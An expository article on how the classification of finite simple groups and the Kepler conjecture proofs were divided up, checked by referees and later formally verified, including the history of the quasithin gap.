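# The classification of finite simple groups and the Flyspeck project: how proofs too large for one person are checked

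## What do the two theorems say, and what does it take to check a proof?

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem of algebra that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The Kepler conjecture, now a theorem of geometry, sets the limit on how tightly equal balls can fill space. No one person can check either proof line by line. Group theorists considered the classification finished around 1980 but closed the last serious gap only in 2004. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998 with the help of long computer calculations. Computers have since checked every logical step of a proof of each theorem, finishing the Kepler conjecture in 2014 and the classification in October 2026.

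### Groups and their simple factors

A cube can be rotated to fit its original outline in 24 ways, because any of its six faces can go on top and the cube can then turn to any of four positions with that face still on top. Following one of these rotations with another gives one of the 24, and every rotation has an inverse that undoes it. The 24 include the *identity*, which leaves the cube as it was. A *group* is any collection of elements with a way of combining them that has these features, provided that the bracketing of a longer combination makes no difference. The number of elements is the group's *order*. A group is *abelian* if it never matters which of two elements comes first. The cube's group is not abelian, because a quarter turn about the vertical axis followed by one about a horizontal axis leaves the cube in a different position from the same two turns made in the opposite sequence.

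The cube's 24 rotations fall into five kinds, and each kind moves the four long diagonals (the lines joining opposite corners) differently.

| Rotation | Number | Effect on the four diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | All stay |
| Quarter turn about an axis through opposite faces | 6 | All four move in a cycle |
| Half turn about an axis through opposite faces | 3 | Two pairs swap |
| Third of a turn about a long diagonal | 8 | Three move in a cycle |
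| Half turn about an axis through opposite edges | 6 | One pair swaps |

Columbia University's course notes *Symmetries of Regular Polyhedra* prove that a cube's rotations produce every rearrangement of its four diagonals, each exactly once. The cube's rotation group is therefore a copy of the symmetric group on four objects, which consists of all 24 ways to rearrange them.

A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. The four turns about the vertical axis, including the identity, form one. If you tip the cube onto its side, make a quarter turn about the vertical, and tip the cube back, the net effect is a quarter turn about a different axis, which is not in the subgroup. A *normal subgroup* is one where tipping the cube, making a turn from the subgroup, and tipping the cube back always gives a turn in the subgroup. The three half turns about the face axes, together with the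 identity, form a normal subgroup of order 4, because this process always turns a half turn about a face axis into a half turn about a face axis.

Normal subgroups matter because we can divide a group by them. If we treat two rotations as the same whenever they differ by an element of this subgroup of order 4, the 24 rotations fall into six blocks that themselves form a group, the *quotient*. Every rotation shuffles the three face axes, and the four elements of the subgroup are exactly the rotations that leave each axis in place, so the quotient is the group of the six possible shuffles of three axes. This breaks the cube's group down into a subgroup of order 4 and a quotient of order 6. A *simple group* is a group with more than one element that cannot be broken down in this way, because its only normal subgroups are itself and the trivial one, which contains just the identity.

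Both pieces of the cube's group split again. Of the six shuffles of the axes, the three that cycle the axes or leave them in place form a normal subgroup, with a quotient of order 2. The group of order 4 has a normal subgroup of order 2, also with a quotient of order 2. For the whole group, this gives a chain of subgroups of orders 24, 12, 4, 2 and 1, each normal in the one before it, with quotients of order 2, 3, 2 and 2. The order of a subgroup divides the order of the group, so a group of prime order has no subgroups except itself and the trivial one. All four quotients are therefore simple and cannot be split further.

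By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, every way of splitting a given finite group like this ends in the same simple factors, each appearing the same number of times, though perhaps in a different sequence. Earl's lecture notes for an Oxford course, *Group Theory* (2025), work through the cyclic group of order 12, which behaves like the hours on a clock face. Three different chains give factors of order 2, 2, 3; 3, 2, 2; and 2, 3, 2. Applied to cyclic groups, the theorem becomes the fact that a whole number breaks into primes in only one way.

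Unlike the prime factors of a number, the simple factors of a group do not determine it. The group of six shuffles of three objects and the cyclic group of order 6 both have simple factors of orders 2 and 3, but only the cyclic group is abelian. The group theorist Ronald Solomon points out in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that there are billions of groups of order 1,024, all with the same ten factors of order 2. A list of the finite simple groups is therefore far from a list of all finite groups, but group theorists can still use it to study them. Michael Aschbacher, one of the classification's main authors, explains in an extract on MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* that they try to reduce a question about all finite groups to one about simple groups, and then go through the list. This method works only if the list is explicit and complete.

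Every simple factor so far has been cyclic of prime order. The smallest simple group of any other kind, and so the smallest nonabelian one, is the alternating group on five letters. It consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. Earl proves that it is simple as follows. A normal subgroup that contains an element must also contain everything the tipping manoeuvre can turn that element into. The manoeuvre therefore divides the group into batches, of sizes 1, 20, 15, 12 and 12, and a normal subgroup contains all or none of each batch. Both batches of 12 consist of rearrangements that move all five objects in a cycle, and the square of any element in one lies in the other, so a normal subgroup contains both or neither. Its order is therefore 1 plus some selection from 20, 15 and 24. If it is not the whole group, its order must be 1, 16, 21, 25, 36, 40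 or 45. The order must also divide 60, and only 1 does, so the group is simple.

### The list, and the proof that it is complete

The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order (these are the only abelian ones);
- an alternating group on five or more letters;
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which arise from matrices and related structures over finite number systems;
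- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family.

Each group in a typical family of Lie type consists of all square matrices of a given size with determinant 1 and entries in a given finite number system, with two matrices counted as equal when one is a multiple of the other. The second-smallest nonabelian simple group, of order 168, is built this way from two-by-two matrices. The sporadic groups range in order from 7,920 to about 8 × 10^53, the order of the Monster. Some authors count a borderline case, the Tits group, as a twenty-seventh sporadic group.

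In the 1860s and 1870s, Émile Mathieu discovered five of the sporadic groups on this list. No more were found until Zvonimir Janko discovered one in 1965, and twenty others followed within about a decade. Solomon (1995) recalls in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that mathematicians often predicted a group before they could prove it existed. For example, Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess predicted the Monster in 1973, but nobody could be certain it existed until Griess constructed it in 1980.

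Proving that the list is complete is a separate task from constructing the groups on it, and accounts for most of the difficulty. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) explains that finding more examples gives no reason to think that the search will ever end. An error in a construction puts a nonexistent group on the list, while an error in the completeness proof can leave out a real group, with no known example to reveal the mistake.

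A completeness proof has to start from an arbitrary finite simple group and show that it is on the list. Richard Brauer proposed a way to do this at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, using involutions and their centralizers. An *involution* is an element of order two, meaning that it is not the identity but doing it twice gives the identity. The *centralizer* of an element is the set of all elements that commute with it, so that it makes no difference which of the two comes first. The cube's group has nine involutions, which are its half turns. The centralizer of the half turn about the vertical axis consists of eight elements, namely the four turns about that axis (counting the identity) and the four half turns about horizontal axes. Brauer's plan was to pick an involution in the unknown group, study its centralizer, which is smaller and easier to handle, and show that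 the centralizer leaves only a few possibilities for the whole group.

The plan only works if the group contains an involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that the only simple groups of odd order are cyclic. All other finite simple groups therefore have even order, and every group of even order contains an involution. The mathematicians who carried out the plan divided the unknown groups into cases, largely by the structure of the centralizers of involutions and of related subgroups.

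### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler described the arrangement that greengrocers use for oranges, now called the face-centered cubic packing, and asserted that "in no other arrangement could more pellets be stuffed into the same container". His claim, in modern terms, is that no packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space has a greater density than this one. Density is the fraction of a spherical container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows.

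The density itself takes only a few lines to work out. Picture a cube with a ball of radius r centered at each of its eight corners and at the middle of each of its six faces. Along the diagonal of a face the balls touch, so the diagonal has length r + 2r + r = 4r, and the side of the cube is 4r/√2 = 2√2 r. An eighth of each corner ball lies inside the cube, and half of each face ball. That makes 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4 balls, and the density is

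4 × (4/3)πr³ ÷ (2√2 r)³ = (16/3)πr³ ÷ 16√2 r³ = π/√18 ≈ 0.7405.

For comparison, balls stacked directly above and beside one another fill about 52 percent of space, by the figures in MathWorld's *Cubic Close Packing*.

Kepler's packing is one of many with density π/√18. One can build it in flat layers, with each ball resting in a hollow of the layer below, and each new layer has two possible positions. Hales notes in *Dense Sphere Packings* that different sequences of choices yield uncountably many packings, all of the same density. The theorem therefore gives the maximum density but does not claim that only one packing attains it. As with the simple groups, giving examples is the easy part. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that no packing whose centers form a regular lattice is denser. The difficulty is ruling out denser irregular packings, of which there are infinitely many.

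A version fit for a computer has to do without phrases like "large container". Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, take balls of radius 1 and represent a packing by the set of their centers, any two of which lie at least 2 apart. Their statement is that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every R ≥ 1, the number of centers at a distance of less than R from the origin is at most

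πR³/√18 + cR².

Dividing the count by R³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/R. The second term accounts for effects at the container's surface and approaches zero as R grows.

### Two ways of checking a proof

A reader with a pencil can check the argument above about the alternating group on five letters in a few minutes, filling in the routine steps. Journals rely on the same kind of reading when they send a paper to referees, experts who examine it before publication. As Hales describes in *Formal Proof*, mathematicians writing for such readers leave out routine steps, assume a great deal of background, and appeal to intuitions that a trained colleague could replace with rigorous argument.

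A reader who shares an author's intuitions can miss the same gaps in a proof. Euclid's first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's center, and assumes that the circles cross, which does not follow from his axioms. Long proofs are also hard to check. Hales's example is a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren about the smoothness of higher-dimensional soap films, which Hales would have felt very fortunate to work through in a year. Anyone who wants to build on such a result has to decide how far to trust the reputation of its author and editors.

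The alternative is a *formal proof*, which Harrison (2008) defines as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed repertoire of steps, usually designed so that a machine can check them. People write and check such proofs in a program called a *proof assistant*, such as HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. *Formalization* is rewriting an ordinary proof in that language. Bourbaki, the collective of mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from its foundations, called the project "absolutely unrealizable", which was a reasonable view when the work had to be done with pen and paper. By one calculation that Hales reports, writing out the number 1 in Bourbaki's basic symbols takes over four trillion of them. Computers and better-designed foundations made formalization practical. It is still laborious because human proofs draw on centuries of published mathematics, while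 a formalization, as Anthropic observes in its account of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, starts from the tiny part that people have already formalized.

A proof assistant is itself a large program, and large programs have bugs. Designers therefore put all the essential logic into a small *kernel*. In HOL Light, which was used for most of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the kernel is a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The rest of the system may search for proofs by any method, reliable or not, but only the kernel can produce a theorem. In teaching slides for the 2023 ITP School, Harrison describes a second design with the same aim, in which the large program writes out a complete proof and a simple, separate program checks it.

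A kernel's individual steps are tiny. Take the proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1), and define addition by the two rules n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Suppose the kernel has already established two theorems:

1 + 1 = S(1 + 0)

S(1 + 0) = S(1)

One of the ten rules is that a = c follows from a = b and b = c. The kernel compares the right side of the first theorem with the left side of the second, finds the same expression, and produces the new theorem 1 + 1 = S(1). This is the desired result, because 2 is defined as S(1). If the second theorem had begun with S(0 + 1), the kernel would have rejected the step. Although 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 are equal, they are different expressions, and someone would first have to prove that they are equal.

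Hales and colleagues judge a HOL Light proof "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than one that has passed ordinary peer review. They use the system, some of them helped build it, and their estimate is not based on measurement. But their reasoning is sound. A referee has to check a whole proof carefully, whereas thousands of HOL Light proofs rely on the same kernel, a few hundred lines of code that people can scrutinize closely. People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because the kernel checks only that the conclusion follows.

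### How large the two proofs are

The original proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. One person would need almost nine years to read it at the pace Hales would have thought a reader lucky to manage with Almgren's paper. The formal version that Axiom, an AI company, released in October 2026 has about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

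One person can read the text of the Kepler proof. It takes up 121 pages in the *Annals of Mathematics* of 2005, and the full version takes up 269 pages in *Discrete and Computational Geometry* of 2006. Most of the proof consists of calculations. The revised proof that Hales and colleagues formalized depends on nearly a thousand inequalities, which they split into more than 23,000 smaller ones, and on 43,078 linear programs, which are systems of linear constraints that a computer must show to have no solution. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. A mailing-list correspondent who signed as Mark estimated that the whole formal proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of script, which expand into billions of steps as small as the one above.

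## How did about a hundred mathematicians divide up the classification?

Brauer's plan let mathematicians split the classification into separate theorems. One of them could take one kind of centralizer, find every simple group in which it occurs, and publish the answer without waiting for anyone else. For almost twenty years people chose such problems more or less as they liked. In 1972, Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University laid out a programme for the whole proof and spent the next decade persuading others to carry it out.

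### From a centralizer back to the group

The alternating group on five letters illustrates Brauer's idea. Each of its involutions swaps two pairs of letters and leaves the fifth alone. There are five choices for the letter left alone and three ways to pair off the other four, so there are 15 involutions. They are the batch of 15 in Earl's proof, so the tipping manoeuvre can turn any of them into any other. Elements related in this way are *conjugates*. The number of conjugates of an element times the order of its centralizer equals the order of the group, so each involution has a centralizer of order 60 ÷ 15 = 4. This centralizer consists of the identity and the three double swaps of the same four letters.

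Brauer wanted to go in the other direction. For example, if a nonabelian finite simple group contains an involution whose centralizer has order 4, the group must be the alternating group on five letters. One proof uses characters, which are numerical summaries of the ways a group can act through matrices, to show that the group has order 60. Only one simple group has that order. In 1958 Brauer, Michio Suzuki and G. E. Wall published a characterization of the whole family of two-by-two matrix groups to which this one belongs.

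Brauer and K. A. Fowler had already given a general reason to expect such theorems. In 1955 they proved that only finitely many finite simple groups can have a given involution centralizer. Lean's *Brauer–Fowler theorem*, a problem page for users of that proof assistant, outlines the proof, which is a counting argument. Let G be a nonabelian simple group of order N, with an involution t whose centralizer has order c. Then t has N/c conjugates, so there are (N/c)² ordered pairs (x, y) of these conjugates. Let g = xy. Because x and y are their own inverses, xgx = yx = g⁻¹. Any two elements that invert g in this way differ by an element that commutes with g, so their number is at most the order of g's centralizer. An element with a small centralizer can therefore be the product of only a few pairs.

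Now let m be the smallest number of conjugates that any element other than the identity has. Every such element has a centralizer of order at most N/m, and counting the pairs gives

(N/c)² ≤ N/c + N × N/m.

The term N/c covers the pairs in which x and y are equal, so that their product is the identity. Dividing by N² gives 1/c² ≤ 1/(cN) + 1/m. N is at least 2c because the centralizer of t is only part of G, so m is at most 2c². Some element other than the identity therefore has at most 2c² conjugates. Each element of G rearranges these conjugates, and the elements that leave them all in place form a normal subgroup, which must be trivial because G is simple. Different elements of G therefore rearrange the conjugates differently, so G has at most (2c²)! elements.

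For a centralizer of order 4, the bound on the group's order is 32!, or about 2.6 × 10^35, although the only such group has 60 elements. No search could go that far, so each centralizer still needed its own theorem. Solomon describes 1950 to 1965 as the period when Brauer and others developed methods for proving these theorems. Sometimes studying a centralizer revealed a previously unknown group. Zvonimir Janko began with a centralizer of order 120, made by combining a group of order 2 with the alternating group on five letters. Remmert and Waldecker recount in *Big mathematics*, a history of the classification, that this led him to his sporadic group of 1965, which has order 175,560.

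Infinitely many groups might be the centralizer of an involution, so mathematicians could not complete the classification by working through centralizers one at a time. They also had to show which of these groups can occur as centralizers in a simple group.

### The smallest missing group

Every group of even order contains an involution, and the proof is short. If we pair each element with its inverse, the elements that are their own inverses stay single. The group has even order, so the number of single elements is also even. The identity is one of them, so there is at least one more, and that is an involution.

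Groups of odd order have no involutions, so Feit and Thompson had to deal with them by other means. They supposed that some nonabelian simple group had odd order, and took the smallest such group. Every simple factor of its proper subgroups is then a smaller simple group of odd order, and so must be cyclic of prime order. They worked out how the group's *local subgroups* would have to fit together, and eventually reached a contradiction. A local subgroup consists of all the elements that carry a given nontrivial subgroup of prime-power order to itself under the tipping manoeuvre, and the centralizer of an involution is an example. Solomon recalls that anyone who wanted to keep working on the classification more or less had to master Feit and Thompson's methods. Thompson then extended these methods, in a series of papers published from 1968, to groups of any order whose local subgroups all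 break down into cyclic factors.

The proof of the classification uses the same method for groups of every order. Suppose that the list of finite simple groups is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. All the simple factors of G's proper subgroups are on the list, because they are smaller than G. The centralizer of an involution in G may therefore be complicated, but its simple factors are all known. If one can show that G must be on the list, then no group is missing.

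This assumption let many people work at once. Someone who studied one kind of centralizer could use the full list for every smaller group before anyone had proved the list complete. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Helsinki, Gorenstein (1978) described the typical task as finding every simple group with some property X, such as having odd order. He pointed out that most of the resulting theorems would stand even if nobody ever finished the classification.

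The list of known simple groups was still growing, however, and a group discovered in one case could create work in another, because mathematicians would have to go back and check whether it could be a piece of a centralizer. They also had to work with groups that might not exist. Nobody had constructed the Monster by 1978, so Gorenstein used "groups of monster type" to mean any simple groups with the predicted order and properties. Others could then treat such a group as known and leave its existence and uniqueness as a separate problem.

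### The main cases

Most groups on the list are groups of Lie type, and the main division of the proof follows whether the finite number system used to build them has an odd or even number of elements. The invertible matrices of a given size over such a system are an example. If the number of elements is odd, 1 and −1 are different, and a typical involution is a diagonal matrix with some entries equal to 1 and the rest to −1. A matrix commutes with it only if it splits into two blocks, one for the 1s and one for the −1s, so the centralizer is a product of two smaller matrix groups of the same kind. If the number of elements is even, 1 + 1 = 0, so 1 and −1 are the same and all those diagonal matrices are the identity. The involutions are instead matrices such as the one with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their centralizers contain a large normal subgroup whose order is a power of 2, and the smaller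 matrix groups no longer appear as separate normal pieces.

An unknown simple group need not consist of matrices, so group theorists had to express this difference in terms that apply to any group. A *component* of a group is a subgroup that is roughly a nonabelian simple group, perhaps enlarged by elements that commute with everything in it. It must be normal in the larger group or be reached from it through a chain of subgroups, each normal in the one before. A group is of *component type* if dividing some involution centralizer by its *core*, the largest normal subgroup of odd order, leaves a group with a component. A group is of *characteristic 2 type* if every local subgroup H for the prime 2 has a normal subgroup Q, of order a power of 2, that contains every element of H that commutes with all of Q.

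Gorenstein and John Walter proved that every simple group with enough commuting involutions falls on one side or the other. A group's *2-rank* is the largest number of independent involutions in it that all commute with one another. The alternating group on five letters, for example, has 2-rank 2. *Daniel Gorenstein*, Aschbacher's (2016) memoir of his colleague, gives the final form of the result, in which a 2-rank of at least 3 is enough. The proof relies on Gorenstein's signalizer functor technique, which combines odd-order subgroups of different centralizers into one subgroup. The technique does not work when the 2-rank is below 3.

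**Small 2-rank** therefore had to be a separate case. The groups of 2-rank 2 came first, but some of the general arguments also ran into trouble at 2-rank 3 and 4. To avoid this, Gorenstein and Koichiro Harada classified every simple group in which no subgroup or quotient of a subgroup has 2-rank above 4. Their list includes several families of groups of Lie type and 19 individual groups, about half of them sporadic. Gorenstein counted some 30 different internal structures, each needing its own branch of the argument. Together with a companion theorem, their result also let mathematicians working on the larger cases assume that any two pairs of commuting involutions were linked through a chain of other pairs, each commuting with the next. They needed this to control the cores of centralizers.

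For groups of **component type**, the task was to carry out Brauer's plan for every group on the list. Group theorists first had to prove the B-conjecture, which says that the core does not obstruct the components, and they did so through the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A theorem of Aschbacher's then shows that some involution has a centralizer made up almost entirely of a single component K. Because K is smaller than the unknown group, it is on the list. The remaining step is to go through the possibilities for K and find all the simple groups with such a centralizer. Janko had solved one such problem, with the alternating group on five letters as K.

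In a group of **characteristic 2 type**, the involution centralizers have no components to recognize. Mathematicians got round this by switching to elements of some odd prime order p. Solomon gives the example of six-by-six matrices over a number system with 4, 16 or some other power of 4 elements. A suitable diagonal matrix of order 3 commutes only with matrices that split into three two-by-two blocks, so its centralizer has three components. The switch works only if the group has enough commuting elements of order p. This is measured by e(G), the largest number of independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order inside a local subgroup for the prime 2.

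When e(G) is at least 4, a 730-page paper by Gorenstein and Richard Lyons shows that the group belongs to one of three types:

- In *standard type*, the switch works, and one has to identify the group from the centralizer of an element of order p.
- In *GF(2) type*, some involution centralizer has a normal subgroup of a very restricted shape. Sixteen of the 26 sporadic groups have a centralizer like this.
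- In *uniqueness type*, one subgroup contains nearly all the relevant structure at odd primes. No such simple groups exist, so the task was to find a contradiction.

Uniqueness type is a separate problem because Suzuki and Helmut Bender's theorem for the prime 2 had no usable counterpart for odd primes.

The groups with e(G) = 3 needed similar but separate treatment. Those with e(G) of 1 or 2 are the **quasithin** groups, which have too few commuting elements of odd order for the switch. Mathematicians had to prove that each is either a small group of Lie type over a number system with an even number of elements or one of a short list of exceptions. Their strategy was to find two local subgroups that generate the whole group, build a geometry from them, and recognize the group from the geometry. This case was still unproved when group theorists announced that they had finished the classification.

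### Gorenstein's programme

Gorenstein trained as an algebraic geometer and came to finite groups through summer work on cryptography for the US government. By 1972 he had written the standard textbook, *Finite Groups*, and proved several of the main theorems on groups of small 2-rank. In lectures in Chicago that June, he set out a sixteen-step programme for finishing the classification, starting from the smallest missing group. For each case he explained what published theorems already covered, suggested how to approach the rest, and said where to expect difficulties. Some steps, such as the groups of small 2-rank, were nearly complete, while others, including the quasithin groups, were wide open. *Finite simple groups and their classification* (Gorenstein, 1974) is a survey based on lectures in Israel and London early in 1973. The Chicago lectures appeared later as an appendix to *The classification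 of finite simple groups I. Simple groups and local analysis* (Gorenstein, 1979).

According to Aschbacher, some senior group theorists regarded the programme as science fiction. Solomon believes that no leading group theorist except Gorenstein expected the classification to be finished in the twentieth century. Parts of the plan were out of date within months. For example, Gorenstein had proposed switching from involutions to elements of order 3, but in the eventual proof the prime had to depend on the group. Still, Aschbacher judges that the plan came remarkably close to that proof. The plan also gave newcomers problems they could work on without first understanding the whole.

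Aschbacher was the most important of these newcomers. He was a graduate student in combinatorics until 1968–69, when he took a course based on a preprint of *Finite Groups*. He changed fields and went to the University of Illinois to work with Suzuki and Walter. By 1976 he had made rapid progress on the B-conjecture, on the groups with e(G) = 1 and on the main problem behind uniqueness type, and as a result almost everyone thought the classification was within reach. That year Franz Timmesfeld also announced a breakthrough on GF(2) type. Solomon describes this as much as a psychological turning point as a mathematical one, because so many of the sporadic groups are of GF(2) type and people could now believe that they would eventually stop finding new ones.

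In the summer of 1976 many of the group theorists met in Duluth, Minnesota. By then Aschbacher, Gorenstein and Lyons, Robert Gilman and Robert Griess, and Geoffrey Mason had between them claimed all the major remaining pieces. That June, Jon Alperin wrote to Feit that he felt "the ball game is over". The work ended up divided roughly as follows.

| Case | Who worked on it |
|---|---|
| Odd order | Feit and Thompson |
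| 2-rank 2 | Gorenstein and Walter; Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein; Lyons |
| Other groups of small 2-rank | Gorenstein and Harada |
| Component type | Aschbacher on the general theory; many others on particular components |
| Characteristic 2 type: standard type | Gilman and Griess |
| Characteristic 2 type: GF(2) type | Timmesfeld, Stephen Smith, Gernot Stroth and others |
| Characteristic 2 type: uniqueness type | Aschbacher |
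| Characteristic 2 type: e(G) = 3 | Aschbacher |
| Characteristic 2 type: quasithin | Mason; later Aschbacher and Smith |

In Helsinki two years later, Gorenstein estimated that the finished proof would fill at least 5,000 journal pages, perhaps 80 percent of which already existed in print or as preprints. The small groups and the companion theorem accounted for some 3,000 pages. For component type, one infinite family and 16 individual groups remained to be tried as K, and Gorenstein expected colleagues to deal with them within about a year. Aschbacher (1979) also thought the end was close when he wrote *An Introduction to the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* in May 1978. They were right that most of the remaining cases needed few new ideas. Gorenstein's page estimate was far below the later figure of about 15,000, though part of the difference may come from which papers one counts.

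### Preprints, meetings and one coordinator

News of a result usually spread long before the journal article appeared. In 1960 Thompson lectured at Oberwolfach, a mathematical institute in West Germany, on an early stage of the work on groups of odd order. Authors also mailed each other preprints, often 200 pages long. Up to about 1975, individuals and seminar groups tried seriously to read most of the new papers. Between 1976 and 1980, at least 3,000 more pages of dense preprints arrived, including an 800-page typescript by Mason on the quasithin groups, and readers could not keep up.

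Meetings mattered at least as much as written work. In *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, a history of the collaboration, Steingart (2012) stresses how much it depended on contact in person. Gorenstein and Walter met during a special year on group theory at the University of Chicago in 1960–61, which Brauer, Feit, Suzuki, Thompson and Alperin also attended. The National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and the Esso Foundation paid for that year. The Air Force gave $133,500 for a similar year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1968–69, while the Duluth meeting cost the National Science Foundation only $8,700. In 1982 Alperin guessed that the whole effort had cost "a few million dollars maybe". There was much less contact across the Iron Curtain. Remmert and Waldecker found a substantial number of relevant Soviet publications but little sign that the two sides exchanged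 results.

No institute ran the classification, and nobody could assign cases. Participants remember Gorenstein suggesting problems, keeping track of progress and telling everyone that they would succeed. They called him the CEO, the godfather or the captain of the team. Much of the evidence for this role comes from later interviews and memoirs, many by people who admired him, and Remmert and Waldecker are still looking for documents that show exactly how he and others divided the work. They doubt that he was indispensable, but they argue that someone had to keep the whole proof in mind, because hundreds of separate theorems prove the classification only if someone shows that together they cover every case. Aschbacher writes that when group theorists agreed in 1981 that they were done, there was probably no detailed outline of how the papers fitted together, except possibly in Gorenstein's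 desk.

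## How was the classification checked, and how did a large gap survive?

Journals checked the classification one article at a time. Referees judged whether each of the 500 or so articles proved its own theorem. No one refereed the whole proof, because no one submitted it as a single work. Referees could therefore catch a mistake in an article, but not notice that an article was missing. The largest gap in the proof was a missing article. Geoffrey Mason never published his work on the quasithin groups, and most of his colleagues believed he had finished it.

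### What the referees did

Referees do not always check every line of an article. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted in the online magazine Plus, describes them as trying to "convince themselves that the methods used are strong enough to prove the main result". Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who had found errors in his own work, is quoted in Nautilus as saying that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. Many papers on the classification contained arguments of this kind. Aschbacher notes in the extract on MacTutor that they also relied on "well-known" results, some of which nobody had proved in print.

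Checking every line could take years. Jean-Pierre Serre, a leading twentieth-century mathematician, told Chong and Leong (1985), in *Interview with Jean-Pierre Serre*, that Claude Chevalley had once run a seminar to give a complete account of the proof of Feit and Thompson's odd-order theorem, and had given up after two years. Serre thought that people who needed such a theorem would probably have to take it on faith, and he was not comfortable with that.

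The leaders of the project knew about the problem. Gorenstein told an audience in Helsinki in 1978 that the 4,000 pages written so far undoubtedly contained many local errors. He and his colleagues had been hurrying to finish and had little time to review earlier work, so he expected their first big task afterwards to be re-examining the entire proof.

### The quasithin gap

Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups. He sent his 800-page typescript to a few people, section by section, over a long period. Others took the case as settled. Aschbacher dated the completion of the classification to the summer of 1980, when Solomon supplied what looked like the last piece, although at least a thousand pages were still unpublished. *An enormous theorem* (Elwes, 2006) quotes a sentence by Gorenstein dating the completion to February 1981. The dates differ partly because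 no final paper existed whose acceptance could mark the end.

In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, mistakenly believing that Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups. The first volume of his detailed survey of the proof, published that year, covered only the groups that are not of characteristic 2 type, so he did not have to work through the quasithin case to write it.

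*Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998) explains that the few people who had the manuscript realized only in the 1990s that it was incomplete, because it had arrived in pieces. Aschbacher had written a continuation that began where Mason stopped and finished the problem, provided that Mason's stated results were true. But he had read the manuscript only superficially, and lemmas seemed to be missing even from the part it covered. Aschbacher believed that Mason had seriously addressed the difficulties and could produce a proof with enough work. By then Mason had moved on to moonshine, the study of unexpected links between the Monster and number theory, and had no interest in going back.

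Outsiders found it hard to get a clear answer about any of this. In 1985 Serre had told Chong and Leong that he believed in the classification "more or less - and rather more than less". He was much blunter in June 2003, when he received the first Abel Prize. In an interview printed in *INFOMAT* (2003), the newsletter of the Norwegian Mathematical Society, he said that he had been arguing for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. Whenever he asked about the quasithin groups, they told him that this was not a gap, just something nobody had written up, and that an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of 800 pages existed, but he could not see how that differed from a gap.

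The specialists had a point, in that nobody expected a new group to turn up and Mason's approach may well have been sound. But Serre was right about the status of the theorem. A proof that a list is complete has to cover every case, and nobody could check lemmas that Mason had not written. (Steingart's history of the collaboration treats the episode as the "uninvention" of a proof.)

Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again in January 1996, according to their progress report, also titled *Quasithin Groups* (1998), and aimed at a more general theorem than Mason's. The work took seven years. *A brief history of the classification of the finite simple groups* (Solomon, 2001) listed Mason's paper as an unpublished typescript and the new proof as "to appear". Solomon predicted in it that the proof would come out in 2001 or 2002. In an *Afterword* to the article, Solomon (2018) recalls that the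 number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to tell him off, because one can never assert that a theorem will be proved until it is.

The new proof appeared in November 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, about 50% longer than the manuscript it replaced. It revealed no new simple group. Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, it closed the last gap, so that "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem".

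### A smaller gap

His caution was justified. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Solomon closed another gap, caused by a miscalculation in the 1960s. A component can be an enlarged version of a simple group, and a number called the order of the *Schur multiplier* limits how much larger it can be. For M22, one of the five groups that Mathieu discovered, Burgoyne and Fong first gave this number as 3 and later revised it to 6. In 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12.

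Group theorists working on component type had the wrong size for the Schur multiplier of M22, so they left out some of its enlarged versions, called covering groups. Harada and Solomon dealt with the missing cases and found no new simple group.

This gap was tiny compared with the quasithin one, but refereeing was no better suited to finding it. An article's own reasoning could be correct even if it used the wrong number. To find the error, a referee would have had to redo a calculation someone else had published years before.

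### Can a proof with errors in it still be a proof?

In October 2004 the Royal Society held a meeting in London on the nature of mathematical proof. In his paper from that meeting, *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) assumes that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such an argument is really a proof. Alan Bundy, one of the organizers, quotes a shorter version of the assumption, "The probability of error is one", in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2005).

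A rough calculation supports Aschbacher's premise. Suppose that each published page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a substantive error, independently of the others. This rate is an assumption, chosen to be generous to the authors. Over 15,000 pages, the expected number of errors is

15,000 × 0.001 = 15,

and the chance that there are none at all is

0.999^15,000 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. With Aschbacher's own estimate of 10,000 pages, one would expect 10 errors, and the chance of none is still only about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of a flawless 15,000 pages, the authors would have had to average no more than one error in about 21,600 pages. Errors probably cluster in difficult papers, which makes a flawless proof somewhat likelier than these figures suggest, but not by enough to rescue it. Formal checking in 2026 did find errors in the published proofs.

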